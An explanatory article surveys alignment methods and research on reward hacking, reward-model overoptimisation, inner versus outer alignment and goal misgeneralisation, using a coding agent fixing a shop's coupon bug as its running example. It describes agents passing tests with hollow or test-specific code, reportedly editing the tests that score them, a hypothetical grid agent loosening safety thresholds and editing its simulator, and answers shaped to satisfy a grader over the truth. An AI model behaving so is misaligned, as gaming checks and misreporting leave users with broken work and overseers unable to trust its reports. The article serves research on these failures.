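# Methods for aligning a system's optimised objectives with user intentions

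## What has to be matched with what

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make systems do what people intend. The problem arises because developers usually train modern systems on something they can measure, such as a user's rating or a test result, instead of writing out the wanted behaviour rule by rule. Training adjusts the system until the measurement is high. The measurement is a proxy, or stand-in, for what the user wants. A system can do well by the proxy without giving the user what they want, and its optimised objective, which is what its choices in fact promote, may match neither the proxy nor the user's intention.

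*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes several projects that are all called "alignment". Some researchers mean that a system reliably carries out the tasks people give it. Others mean that it does not create or worsen harmful trends in society, or that a very capable future system does not take over and steer the world somewhere undesirable. These aims can conflict. For example, reducing how often a model fabricates answers makes it more reliable, but people worried about takeover may object that this makes a possibly misaligned system more competent. Matching one system's objective to one user's intention is closest to task reliability, though its main concern, that a system will competently pursue the wrong thing, comes from the work on takeover.

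### A coding agent and its user

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit source code. Suppose its developers trained it on programming tasks by rewarding attempts that passed automatic tests. Its user owns an online shop whose checkout charges the wrong total when a customer applies a coupon to an item already on sale. The user wants working software and expresses that wish as an instruction. In training, the developers had to turn similar instructions into a score, and the score shaped the agent's policy, which is its learned way of choosing what to do in each situation. The policy then produces behaviour in a code base that wasn't part of the training. Some of what the user wants can be lost at each of these steps.

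A user types "fix the coupon bug" and does not mention that invoices must still add up, that refunds must keep working, or that the next programmer must be able to read the code. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen language model team observes that people often cannot spell out what they expect until something violates it. The team found real training tasks with instructions that were only a few words long and gave the agent nothing to act on, and others that pointed to a private Slack discussion the agent could not open.

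According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), a user's "intention" may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Once the result is known, people can easily pick whichever meaning makes the system look good or bad. For example, if the corrected totals cost the shop money, the owner may come to feel that nobody asked for them. The paper sensibly recommends specifying the target beforehand. A bad outcome does not by itself prove misalignment, since an aligned system can also have an accident.

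The shop owner plays no part in training the agent, which learned earlier from tasks that developers assembled out of other people's projects. The Qwen Team's recipe starts from a pull request, a proposed change to a public code base. It separates the fix from the tests that came with it, restores the code to its state before the fix, and keeps the task only if the tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. This shows that the tests detect that particular bug, but not that they check what the instruction asks for, which is harder to judge. The team built a model-based reviewer and compared its verdicts with human annotations. In every version, the reviewer's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, with 100 perfect) was above 90 for judging whether an instruction was clear, but only between 75 and 81 for judging whether the tests matched the instruction.

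Mismatched tests can reject correct solutions. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, cites an audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real repository problems, in which at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Tests also accept wrong solutions. Rajan took 873 patches (proposed code edits) that had passed their tests and been used to train an open coding agent, but were worded differently from the reference fix, and ran each alongside that fix. In 19.4% of cases, the two gave different answers on an input that the task description mentions. Many of those differences were harmless changes in ordering or formatting, but a language-model reviewer judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong fixes. That rate is an estimate, because no person labelled the patches and a second model reviewer flagged more of them, but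 one of the patches was clearly wrong because it skipped the exact path that the test inspected.

Such scores also leave open what the agent learns. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) points out that any scoring rule gives many different behaviours the same score. Wherever the tests are good, an agent that aims at working software and one that aims at passing tests earn the same reward, so the score favours neither. Training may even reward passing the tests, which is a means, as though it were the end.

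The shop's code may have few tests, or none that cover coupons, and even code that passes its tests may not be useful. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic grader, even after adjusting for their own inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had in fact merged). They rejected some changes over style and project conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The agents, none newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, had one attempt and no feedback, so the result measures the gap between a proxy (passing tests) and its target (useful code), not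 the limit of what agents can do.

### Intent alignment

Not all of these losses are alignment failures. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator H when it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano used the more specific term "intent alignment" for this property. The definition covers an AI's motive, not its knowledge or ability. If an assistant buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, the assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned.

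An agent that misunderstands how coupons and sale prices combine, and so writes a wrong fix while trying to write a right one, is aligned but incompetent. An agent that recognises the amounts in the tests and writes code that returns the expected totals for those amounts only is misaligned, though it may be highly competent. An agent can also follow an instruction literally but go against the owner's intention, for example by repairing the coupon calculation exactly as asked despite every sign that the repair will break the invoices. On Christiano's account, an aligned assistant also tries to clear up doubts in the way the user wants, asking when the decision matters enough and its guess is uncertain enough to justify the interruption.

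Separating what an agent knows from what it aims at matters because errors in each need different remedies. More knowledge helps an agent that has the right aim. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes a system that predicts the results of possible plans and then ranks them by a learned estimate of reward. If that estimate has a systematic bias, better prediction makes the system better at planning towards the wrong goal.

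Christiano concedes that the definition is "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a trained network, and equating a system's motive with whatever its training optimised looks like an error. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but that does not mean humans aim at it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), much current safety research uses a thinner definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", partly because scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. This definition is easier to test, but recorded behaviour covers only the situations somebody has tried. The term "optimised objective" is a compromise between the two definitions. It makes no claim about inner wants but covers what the system's choices would promote in untried situations.

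### How scores become behaviour

Most of the methods in this field use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts to receive more of it. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces it with the example of a thermostat that measures the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches at random, but over many rounds of trial and error it settles on a policy such as "on if below 70°F, otherwise off".

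A language model starts with most of its abilities, which it gained from earlier training on large amounts of text. Developers take a prompt, let the model produce several outputs, have a grader score them, and adjust the model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For a coding agent, one attempt may contain dozens of commands and edits. The Qwen Team notes that test-based training typically scores only the final state of the code, not the steps the agent took to reach it.

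When no program can score a model's output, people have to judge it. Asking them to rate every attempt would be far too slow, so reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a second model to predict their judgements. Developers first train the main model, called the policy, to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and train the second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgements as a score. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy using the reward model's scores. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage, by Lambert's account. The policy therefore learns from predictions of the raters' judgements, and the raters can judge only what they see. Ngo and colleagues cite an early case in which human feedback was meant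 to teach a simulated claw to grab a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, so the raters rewarded it.

With automatically checked rewards, a program replaces the reward model and returns a positive reward for a correct result and 0 otherwise. *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's book, gives the example of writing a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, which is checked by testing whether the tenth equals 55. A function that always returns 55 would also pass. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) observes that when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker judges the proof, the measured result and the wanted result are the same. There is no such checker for a task like building working software for a shop.

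Pushed hard enough, a model will drift into odd outputs that happen to score well, so developers usually charge it for moving away from its starting point. The charge uses the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the trained model, P, and the starting model, Q, give to each possible output x:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the trained model and the starting model give every output the same probability. It grows fastest where the trained model often produces outputs that the starting model almost never did. As Lambert explains, training then maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, and developers choose β.

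Suppose, as an invented example, that the starting model takes a test-specific shortcut in 1% of attempts and makes a genuine attempt in the rest. If training raises the shortcut's share to 50% and nothing else changes, the KL divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.61. If shortcuts always pass and genuine attempts pass 60% of the time, the average reward rises from 0.604 to 0.80, a gain of about 0.20. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.16, so the shift is still a net gain. With β at 0.2, the penalty is 0.32, which exceeds the gain in reward. An equally large shift towards better behaviour would incur the same penalty, because KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, not whether it has improved.

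### Outer and inner alignment

Alignment requires two separate matches. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the names most researchers now use for them. Outer alignment means that the objective used in training matches what the developers intend. Inner alignment means that the objective the trained system pursues matches the one used in training.

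Their toy example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. The doors in every training maze happen to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" produce the same behaviour and reward. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the agent may competently head for either a door or a red object. Because the reward was correct, going to a red object would be an inner alignment failure.

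The patch that skipped the tested path is an outer failure because the tests rewarded it, and better tests would have helped. But even if every test had been perfect, and the error message in every training task had stopped only once the program worked, an agent might still have learned to make error messages stop rather than to make programs work. In the shop, it could then suppress the message and leave the price wrong. Improving the tests on those training tasks would not have separated the two aims.

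The split between outer and inner alignment is less clean than the names suggest. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) defined inner alignment for systems that internally search for options scoring high on some objective represented inside them. They stressed that a system can serve a purpose without doing this, as a bottle cap does when it keeps water in. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) formally defines a variant, external and internal alignment, in which internal alignment requires training to produce a model that does as well as possible on the training objective. A model that is merely undertrained fails this requirement, but under the 2019 definition a weak system may have exactly the right objective. The 2019 definition is therefore more useful for separating a system's motive from its competence.

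### Two senses in which sampling falls short

Language models answer differently on different tries, so nearly every alignment technique has a simple alternative, pooling, which draws several outputs and combines them, for example by taking a majority vote or keeping the one that scores best. A more elaborate technique has to do better than pooling with the same amount of computation, and pooling is often stronger than it looks. For example, when judging whether tests matched instructions, the Qwen Team's reviewer had an F1 score of 75.0 with a majority of three votes. Adding worked examples raised the score to 78.7, but using five votes without the examples raised it almost as much, to 78.4. Showing the reviewer the reference fix as well brought the score to 81.2, a gain the extra votes did not match. Finding out whether a technique does better than pooling requires running this comparison.

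Sampling falls short as evidence for a different reason. Averaging the scores of many outputs may not show what a system has learned. An average over ten thousand mazes with red doors cannot show whether the agent seeks doors or red things, and ten thousand more such mazes would only make the average more precise. Even when the sample includes situations that would reveal the difference, they may be too rare to move the average. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe two driving models trained to imitate people. One predicts ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better but handles rare hazards much worse. Because wide roads are common, it can get the better average score even though it is far more dangerous. The same problem arises with the coding agent, since one would expect a high pass rate whether it aims to produce working software or to pass tests.

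The steps below cover how the gap arises and then how to close it, in order: stating the intention, learning an objective from feedback, judging work the user cannot check, optimising an imperfect signal without exploiting its errors, and training for behaviour that carries over to new situations. The comparison with pooling and the question of evidence follow, because both apply to every method.

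## How the gap between intended and pursued goals arises

A coding agent can learn to pursue something other than working software for several reasons. Its training score may reward a step towards the goal as if that step were the goal. The score may track the goal at first, then diverge from it as training moves the agent further from its starting point. Or the score may be correct on every training task but consistent with two different aims, so the agent could learn either one. Researchers have described each of these problems precisely enough to calculate its effects or reproduce it in small experiments.

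### Means rewarded as ends

A person's choice doesn't show whether they want something for itself, as an end, or for what it leads to, as a means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) illustrate this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with an AI assistant that sees its user, Alice, choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. If she enjoys ice cream more but eats vegetables for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

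The same ambiguity arises when a person compares two unfinished attempts to fix the coupon bug. They would probably prefer the attempt that has already found the faulty line, because it is more likely to lead to a repair. But finding the line does not help the shop unless a repair follows.

To make this exact, Marklund and colleagues separate reward from value. The reward r(s) is what a situation s is worth in itself. Its value V\*(s) is the total reward, over and above the long-run average, that somebody acting as well as possible can expect from s onwards. A proxy r̂ conflates the two if, for some positive number c and some constant k,

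$$c\,\hat{r} + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1$$

β is the degree of conflation (unrelated to the β that weights the KL penalty). When β is close to 0, the proxy is almost pure reward, and when β is 1, it is pure anticipated value. The constants c and k only stretch and shift the scale, which doesn't change which policy is best.

Conflation arises easily when a reward model learns from people's choices. The usual method shows people two short clips of behaviour and assumes that they prefer the one containing more reward. But people also look ahead and care about the situation each clip ends in. If both clips start in the same situation and last one step, the choice depends on the value of the situation reached, and the method wrongly treats that value as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, linking all the situations, the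 learned reward equals V\* plus a constant, so the degree of conflation is 1. More data of the same kind would not help, because the assumption about how people choose is wrong. With longer clips, the researchers expect the method to learn some mixture of reward and value.

How much harm this does depends on the environment. The paper's main example has three states, called common, means and end. In the common state, the agent gets a reward of 0 per step, and each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of succeeding. If it succeeds, the agent moves to the means state, where it loses 1. From there it can stay, losing 1 at every step, or move to the end state, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

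Let M = 20 and ε = 0.01. The intended policy always moves on. One round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. The total reward for a round is 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the proxy is correct everywhere except at the means, where it gives a reward of 1 instead of −1.

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.19 | 0.21 |
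| Wait at the means for ever | −1 | 1 |

The policy that maximises the proxy reward waits at the means forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result in this environment. Under the conditions derived in the paper's extended version, a smaller proxy reward at the means has the same effect, provided it is above about 0.2. With these numbers, a degree of conflation of just over 0.06 is enough.

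Marklund and colleagues prove that in this environment any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst outcome once M is large enough and ε is small enough. If the proxy comes from the one-step comparisons described above, M does not have to be large. When ε is 0.01, any M above about 1.01 is enough. The worst outcome arises because the agent can't return to the end often but can stay indefinitely at the means, which has high value and low reward.

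Developers often reward intermediate steps because an agent learns faster if it doesn't have to wait for the final result. The three-state example shows that these rewards can also give the agent a reason to stop halfway, and older experiments with games show the same thing. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key, but an agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the ladder's top rung indefinitely. In a boat race with added rewards for hitting targets along the course, the agent drove in circles, hitting the same targets without finishing the lap. Intermediate rewards can be safe if they have the right form. Ng, Harada and Russell published a construction in 1999 that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but a reward model fitted to people's choices won't necessarily take that form.

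The theorem on slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also say their definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They still expect anticipation to influence it heavily. A coding agent gains nothing by lingering if its developers score only the final state of the code. An agent that maintained the shop's code for months and received a small reward each time a failing test began to pass would be more exposed, because it could keep breaking and repairing the same function.

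### Optimising a proxy too hard

Even a proxy that doesn't favour means over ends can fail, because every learned score has errors and optimisation favours high-scoring outputs, including those that score high by mistake. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect carefully in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on pairs of answers that the gold model had labelled. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy while tracking the gold score,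 using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

The gold score first rose and then fell. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised outputs and the starting model's. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. As an illustration, let a be 1 and b be 0.1. The gold score then climbs to 2.5 at d = 5 and is back at 0, the starting model's level, at d = 10, even though the proxy score has kept rising.

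For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows very slowly with n. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, so with these constants the peak would be out of reach in practice. The experiments went up to 60,000 answers, or a d of about 3.2. Smaller proxies had a larger b, and their gold scores peaked sooner. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

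For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d(a − b log d). Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the starting model for the same improvement, so a given KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to outputs leaving the range on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise normally distributed and equally variable, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score would keep rising.

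Their gold model stood in for human raters, so the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, including errors by raters who cannot check the work. They also thought that the language models of 2022 were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and warned that the formulas might no longer hold once models could. Coding agents have since become capable of this, and some have reportedly modified the tests that score them.

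### What later work changed

The same rise and fall also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements serve as the gold standard. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

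*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also gives theoretical conditions under which the true reward has at most one turning point as best-of-n selection gets stronger. That turning point can be a peak, as in the 2022 experiments, or a trough, where the true reward falls before it rises.

The true reward does not always rise at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning using a proxy reward based on surface features such as length. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. Stopping such a run early would save computation, but the true reward would have no peak at which to stop.

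*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) questions whether a small KL divergence means that a policy is safe. The problem arises when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the starting model produces a certain useless output once in a million attempts, and the proxy overrates it by 10,000 points. If training makes this output appear once in a thousand attempts, the average proxy score rises by about 10 without any improvement in the work, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006. Bounded rewards prevent this, as do light-tailed errors. The paper also notes that training may not find such policies even when they exist. A test suite that returns only pass or fail is bounded, so the coding agent is safe from this failure, though not from others.

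The 2022 formulas also left open how the amount of preference data affects the result. One would expect a proxy trained on more comparisons to withstand more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified setting in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

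$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The best of N draws from a normal distribution beats the average by an amount that grows only as the square root of log N, and finding the best draw takes comparisons. More optimisation can therefore still bring gains while K is below about log M, but beyond that point there is too little data to support more.

They tested the dependence on M, the number of comparisons, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, raising M from 600 to 300,000. Across the settings, the square root of log M explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the highest gold reward reached. For the smallest proxy, log M itself fitted about equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Using 500 times as much data raises the square root of log M only from about 2.5 to 3.6.

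In this theory, the gain levels off but does not have to fall. If a proxy were the best possible estimate of the true reward given its comparisons, optimising it harder would never lower the expected true reward. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured therefore reflects the proxies' overconfident errors on unfamiliar outputs, not just a shortage of data.

### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

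In these experiments, overoptimisation produces bad answers. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that overoptimisation by a sufficiently capable agent would tend to produce catastrophes. Their argument concerns consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. Such objectives are attractive because a developer can reward a result, such as a cure for cancer, without knowing how to achieve it.

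An agent that acts at random is useless but fairly harmless. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective is far more dangerous, because it can rearrange the world to suit a goal that has nothing to do with what people want. To be safe, the objective has to contain enough information about people's preferences to pick out a good outcome. Since the developer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent can reach, the objective has to rank many good outcomes, so that at least one is reachable.

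Under their assumptions, the information needed, in bits, is at least

$$\frac{1}{p} \times D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(v)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(u)\big)$$

Here v is the lowest acceptable average reward, and u is slightly above what an agent would achieve by maximising the best objective chosen without any information. Bern(v) is a coin that lands heads with probability v, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for the outcome that is easiest on average across environments.

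For example, if v is 0.5, u is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the KL term is about 2.3 bits, so the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes. Language models train on much more text than that. The paper reaches a far larger figure because it assumes that safe outcomes are vastly rarer. It estimates that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. The alarming conclusion therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

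Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its objective rewards fewer power outages and code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its score improves while the risk of a major blackout grows. A developer who foresaw this could rule it out, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

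The most questionable assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about whether another would be. Sorting outcomes into groups, with perfect generalisation within a group and none between groups, relaxes this assumption and yields a bound of the same form. Human preferences surely have more structure than this. The theory also assumes that the developer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. It does not cover agents that keep asking for feedback, or systems whose parameters are frozen after training, as the shop's coding agent might be.

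The paper also proves a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Even with an objective that contains little information about people's preferences, an agent can do better than random behaviour if it optimises only gently. The best-of-n experiments showed the same pattern, where some optimisation helped and too much did harm.

### Two policies that fit the same training data

A system can also learn the wrong policy from data that contain no mistakes. Christiano considers an AI that developers train both to do a task, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. If the AI buys a stock because it predicts a merger, it should be able to tell its user about the merger. The developers can train it only on questions people can answer reliably, and they hope it will be as honest about the rest.

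Christiano's "intended policy" answers every question honestly by translating what the AI knows into ordinary language. The "instrumental policy" answers well only because good answers score well in training. It might, for example, predict what a human would say and say that. Both policies do well on the training questions, but they differ on questions no human could have answered. Suppose the shop owner asks whether the coupon fix is safe to release, and the agent has information that refunds now fail in a case the tests don't cover. The intended policy mentions the refunds, while the instrumental policy answers as a reviewer would after seeing only the passing tests.

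Christiano gives several reasons why training might find the instrumental policy:

- **Errors in the labels.** If people make predictable mistakes, a system that predicts those mistakes scores higher than one that answers correctly. Suppose that 2% of the training answers are wrong in a predictable way. The honest policy loses marks on that 2%, and the policy that predicts people does not.
- **Reuse of a model of people.** An AI that makes money or writes software for customers already has to predict what people will do. It can reuse that ability to predict their answers. Honest answering may need new machinery to translate the AI's internal concepts into language.
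- **Mismatched concepts.** The AI may represent the world in terms that people don't use. It could learn to translate its knowledge into human concepts or observations first and then work out an answer from those. Anything that doesn't survive the translation is lost, so an AI that knew the simulated claw had missed the ball might still report the grasp that the camera showed.

Optimists reply that honest answering is simpler to learn, since "answer as well as you can" looks like a shorter rule than "work out what the person marking this would believe, and say that". According to Christiano, a large share of optimistic machine-learning researchers expect capable models to generalise honestly for roughly this reason, while many alignment researchers doubt that the approach can work at all. Christiano himself looks for the simplest case in which training would go wrong before concluding that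 the problem is hard.

The disagreement depends on what counts as simple. A rule's length in English may not match how hard it is for a network to implement, since a long rule may be easy if the network already has the parts. This weakens the optimists' case especially for language models, whose early training consists of predicting what people write. However, developers can remove many label errors by training only on clear cases, which would eliminate the instrumental policy's advantage in score. Christiano has proposed penalising only answers that are unambiguously worse than an alternative, but thought that many problems would remain. Even with clean labels, the two policies would score equally, so something other than the score would have to determine which one the network learns.

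### Correct rewards that teach the wrong goal

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises the simplest case of goal misgeneralisation, in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to where the coin had been. As with the red doors in the maze, the reward was correct, but in training it fitted both the goal of collecting the coin and the goal of reaching that place.

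*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure by a system's behaviour, without requiring the system to represent a goal internally. In the new situation, the system must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task well, but its behaviour must fit some other goal instead. This separates pursuing the wrong goal from losing the ability to do the task. One agent in the paper had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and during training it could follow an expert that knew the order. With its view turned upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a loss of ability. When the expert was replaced with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that partner and repeatedly incurred penalties, even though it could observe them.

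An agent that stood still or moved at random would have avoided most of those penalties, so a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

Another experiment shows how much the range of training situations matters. An agent earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained one version on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, this version kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, removed the problem.

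The same thing can happen without training on rewards. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. Given "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?", although its instructions were to give the result once all the values were known.

More recent work reproduces the failure in reinforcement learning for language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models with the correct answer always placed at option A. Every reward was correct, but a model earned the same reward whether it solved the problem or simply chose A. They then tested the models with the answers shuffled.

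A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters got about 26% of the answers right and chose A 99% of the time. The same model trained on shuffled answers got 67% right. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters also learned the shortcut of choosing A, but Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters largely continued to solve the problems. Size alone therefore doesn't determine which goal a model learns, though the results from the larger Qwen models offer the optimists some support. The training may also have favoured the shortcut, because it began with a stage in which the models gave only a letter, without reasoning.

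Some models worked out the correct number and then chose A anyway. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, a language-model judge found this in 66% of cases, but a stricter check that compared the numbers found it in only 19%. This resembles Christiano's instrumental policy because the answer follows the reward rather than the model's own solution. But a habit of choosing A would produce the same result, so it would take more direct evidence to show that the models were predicting a grader.

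The tendency to choose A also spread to other subjects and persisted after its cause was removed. After 200 steps of retraining with shuffled answers, some models recovered on mathematics, but two of the three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still chose A on about 84% of questions in a small test covering subjects such as biology and logic. In a separate single-prompt test before any retraining, Mishra and colleagues gave this model a choice between a harmful act and honest work. It chose the harmful act in 84% of attempts when that was option A, and never when it was option B.

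When the reward does not distinguish between two goals, other features of training determine which one the system pursues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them first on one target and then on another. They placed each agent in mazes containing pairs of objects, most of which had never been its targets, and recorded which object it reached first. The agents' choices were largely consistent. A single score per object for each agent predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

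The agent preferred features that were easy to notice and those it had learned first. Shape generally mattered more than colour, so an agent trained on red doors might well go on seeking doors. This would match the designer's wishes only by luck, since the reward would have done nothing to bring it about. The agent still preferred features of the first target after training on the second. When the two targets shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and the agent learned less about the new ones, so reversing the order of training could change its final preferences. The experiments used small networks in simple mazes, but developers also train language models in stages, and the result suggests that a goal learned early may survive later training that never rewards it.

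Ordinary training allows goal misgeneralisation because it maximises average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that the failure can occur when training approximately maximises expected reward, but not when it minimises worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable reward. Minimising the worst case gives full weight to rare situations, which barely affect an average. In gridworld tests, existing regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralisation better than ordinary training on random environments, although they did not always find the policy the theorem describes.

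## Stating the intention: instructions, written rules and questions to the user

Even a system that learns exactly what its training rewards cannot act on an intention that nobody has conveyed to it. The first step in alignment is therefore to express what the user wants in a form the system can use.

### What a prompt leaves out

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes a user's intention as a mental model of how the finished work should fit the world, including the options the user has already rejected and why. The prompt is a lossy projection of this model because it omits whatever the user assumed or ruled out without writing it down. An agent working from the prompt can therefore satisfy it to the letter and still violate the intent. Belenky and colleagues regard this as reward hacking by a deployed agent, with the prompt as the proxy.

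An agent asked to "make it fast" may write fast code that nobody can maintain. If the user asks for maximum test coverage, it may write tests that run every line and check nothing. Suppose the shop's owner once tried rounding each discounted item separately, but stopped because the invoices no longer added up. The instruction "Fix the coupon bug" doesn't mention this, so the agent may bring the old rounding back.

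The comparison with training is slightly overstated, because training is guided only by the reward, while a language model interprets a prompt using a great deal of knowledge about what people usually mean. An aligned agent treats the prompt as evidence of the intention, not as the thing to maximise. It can infer that a coupon fix shouldn't break refunds, but not that the owner has already abandoned one way of rounding, unless that is recorded somewhere.

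Belenky and colleagues suggest studying the hacks recorded in Terminal-Wrench, a collection of agents' attempts at command-line tasks, to find what each task's author left unspecified. In 2,243 of these attempts, the agent produced a hollow implementation that passed the checks without doing the work. The collection's makers had prompted agents to look for hacks, so the figure indicates how much loose checks allow, not how often agents would exploit them unprompted.

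Users may not have fully decided what they want when they write the prompt. In *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, a survey of image generation, Yan and Cheng (2026) point out that users often clarify their goals by generating an image, looking at it and revising the request. The shop's owner may likewise decide how coupons should apply to sale items only after seeing the first corrected total. An early draft would help such a user more than a longer first prompt.

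### When the user's picture of the task is wrong

An instruction can also fail because the user is mistaken about the situation. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan define the user's expectations as limits on how often the system should reach certain states, with a limit of zero for states that must never occur. The user chooses a reward function that would produce behaviour meeting every expectation if the task were as they believe it to be. The reward function is misspecified if at least one policy that maximises it in the real task breaks an expectation.

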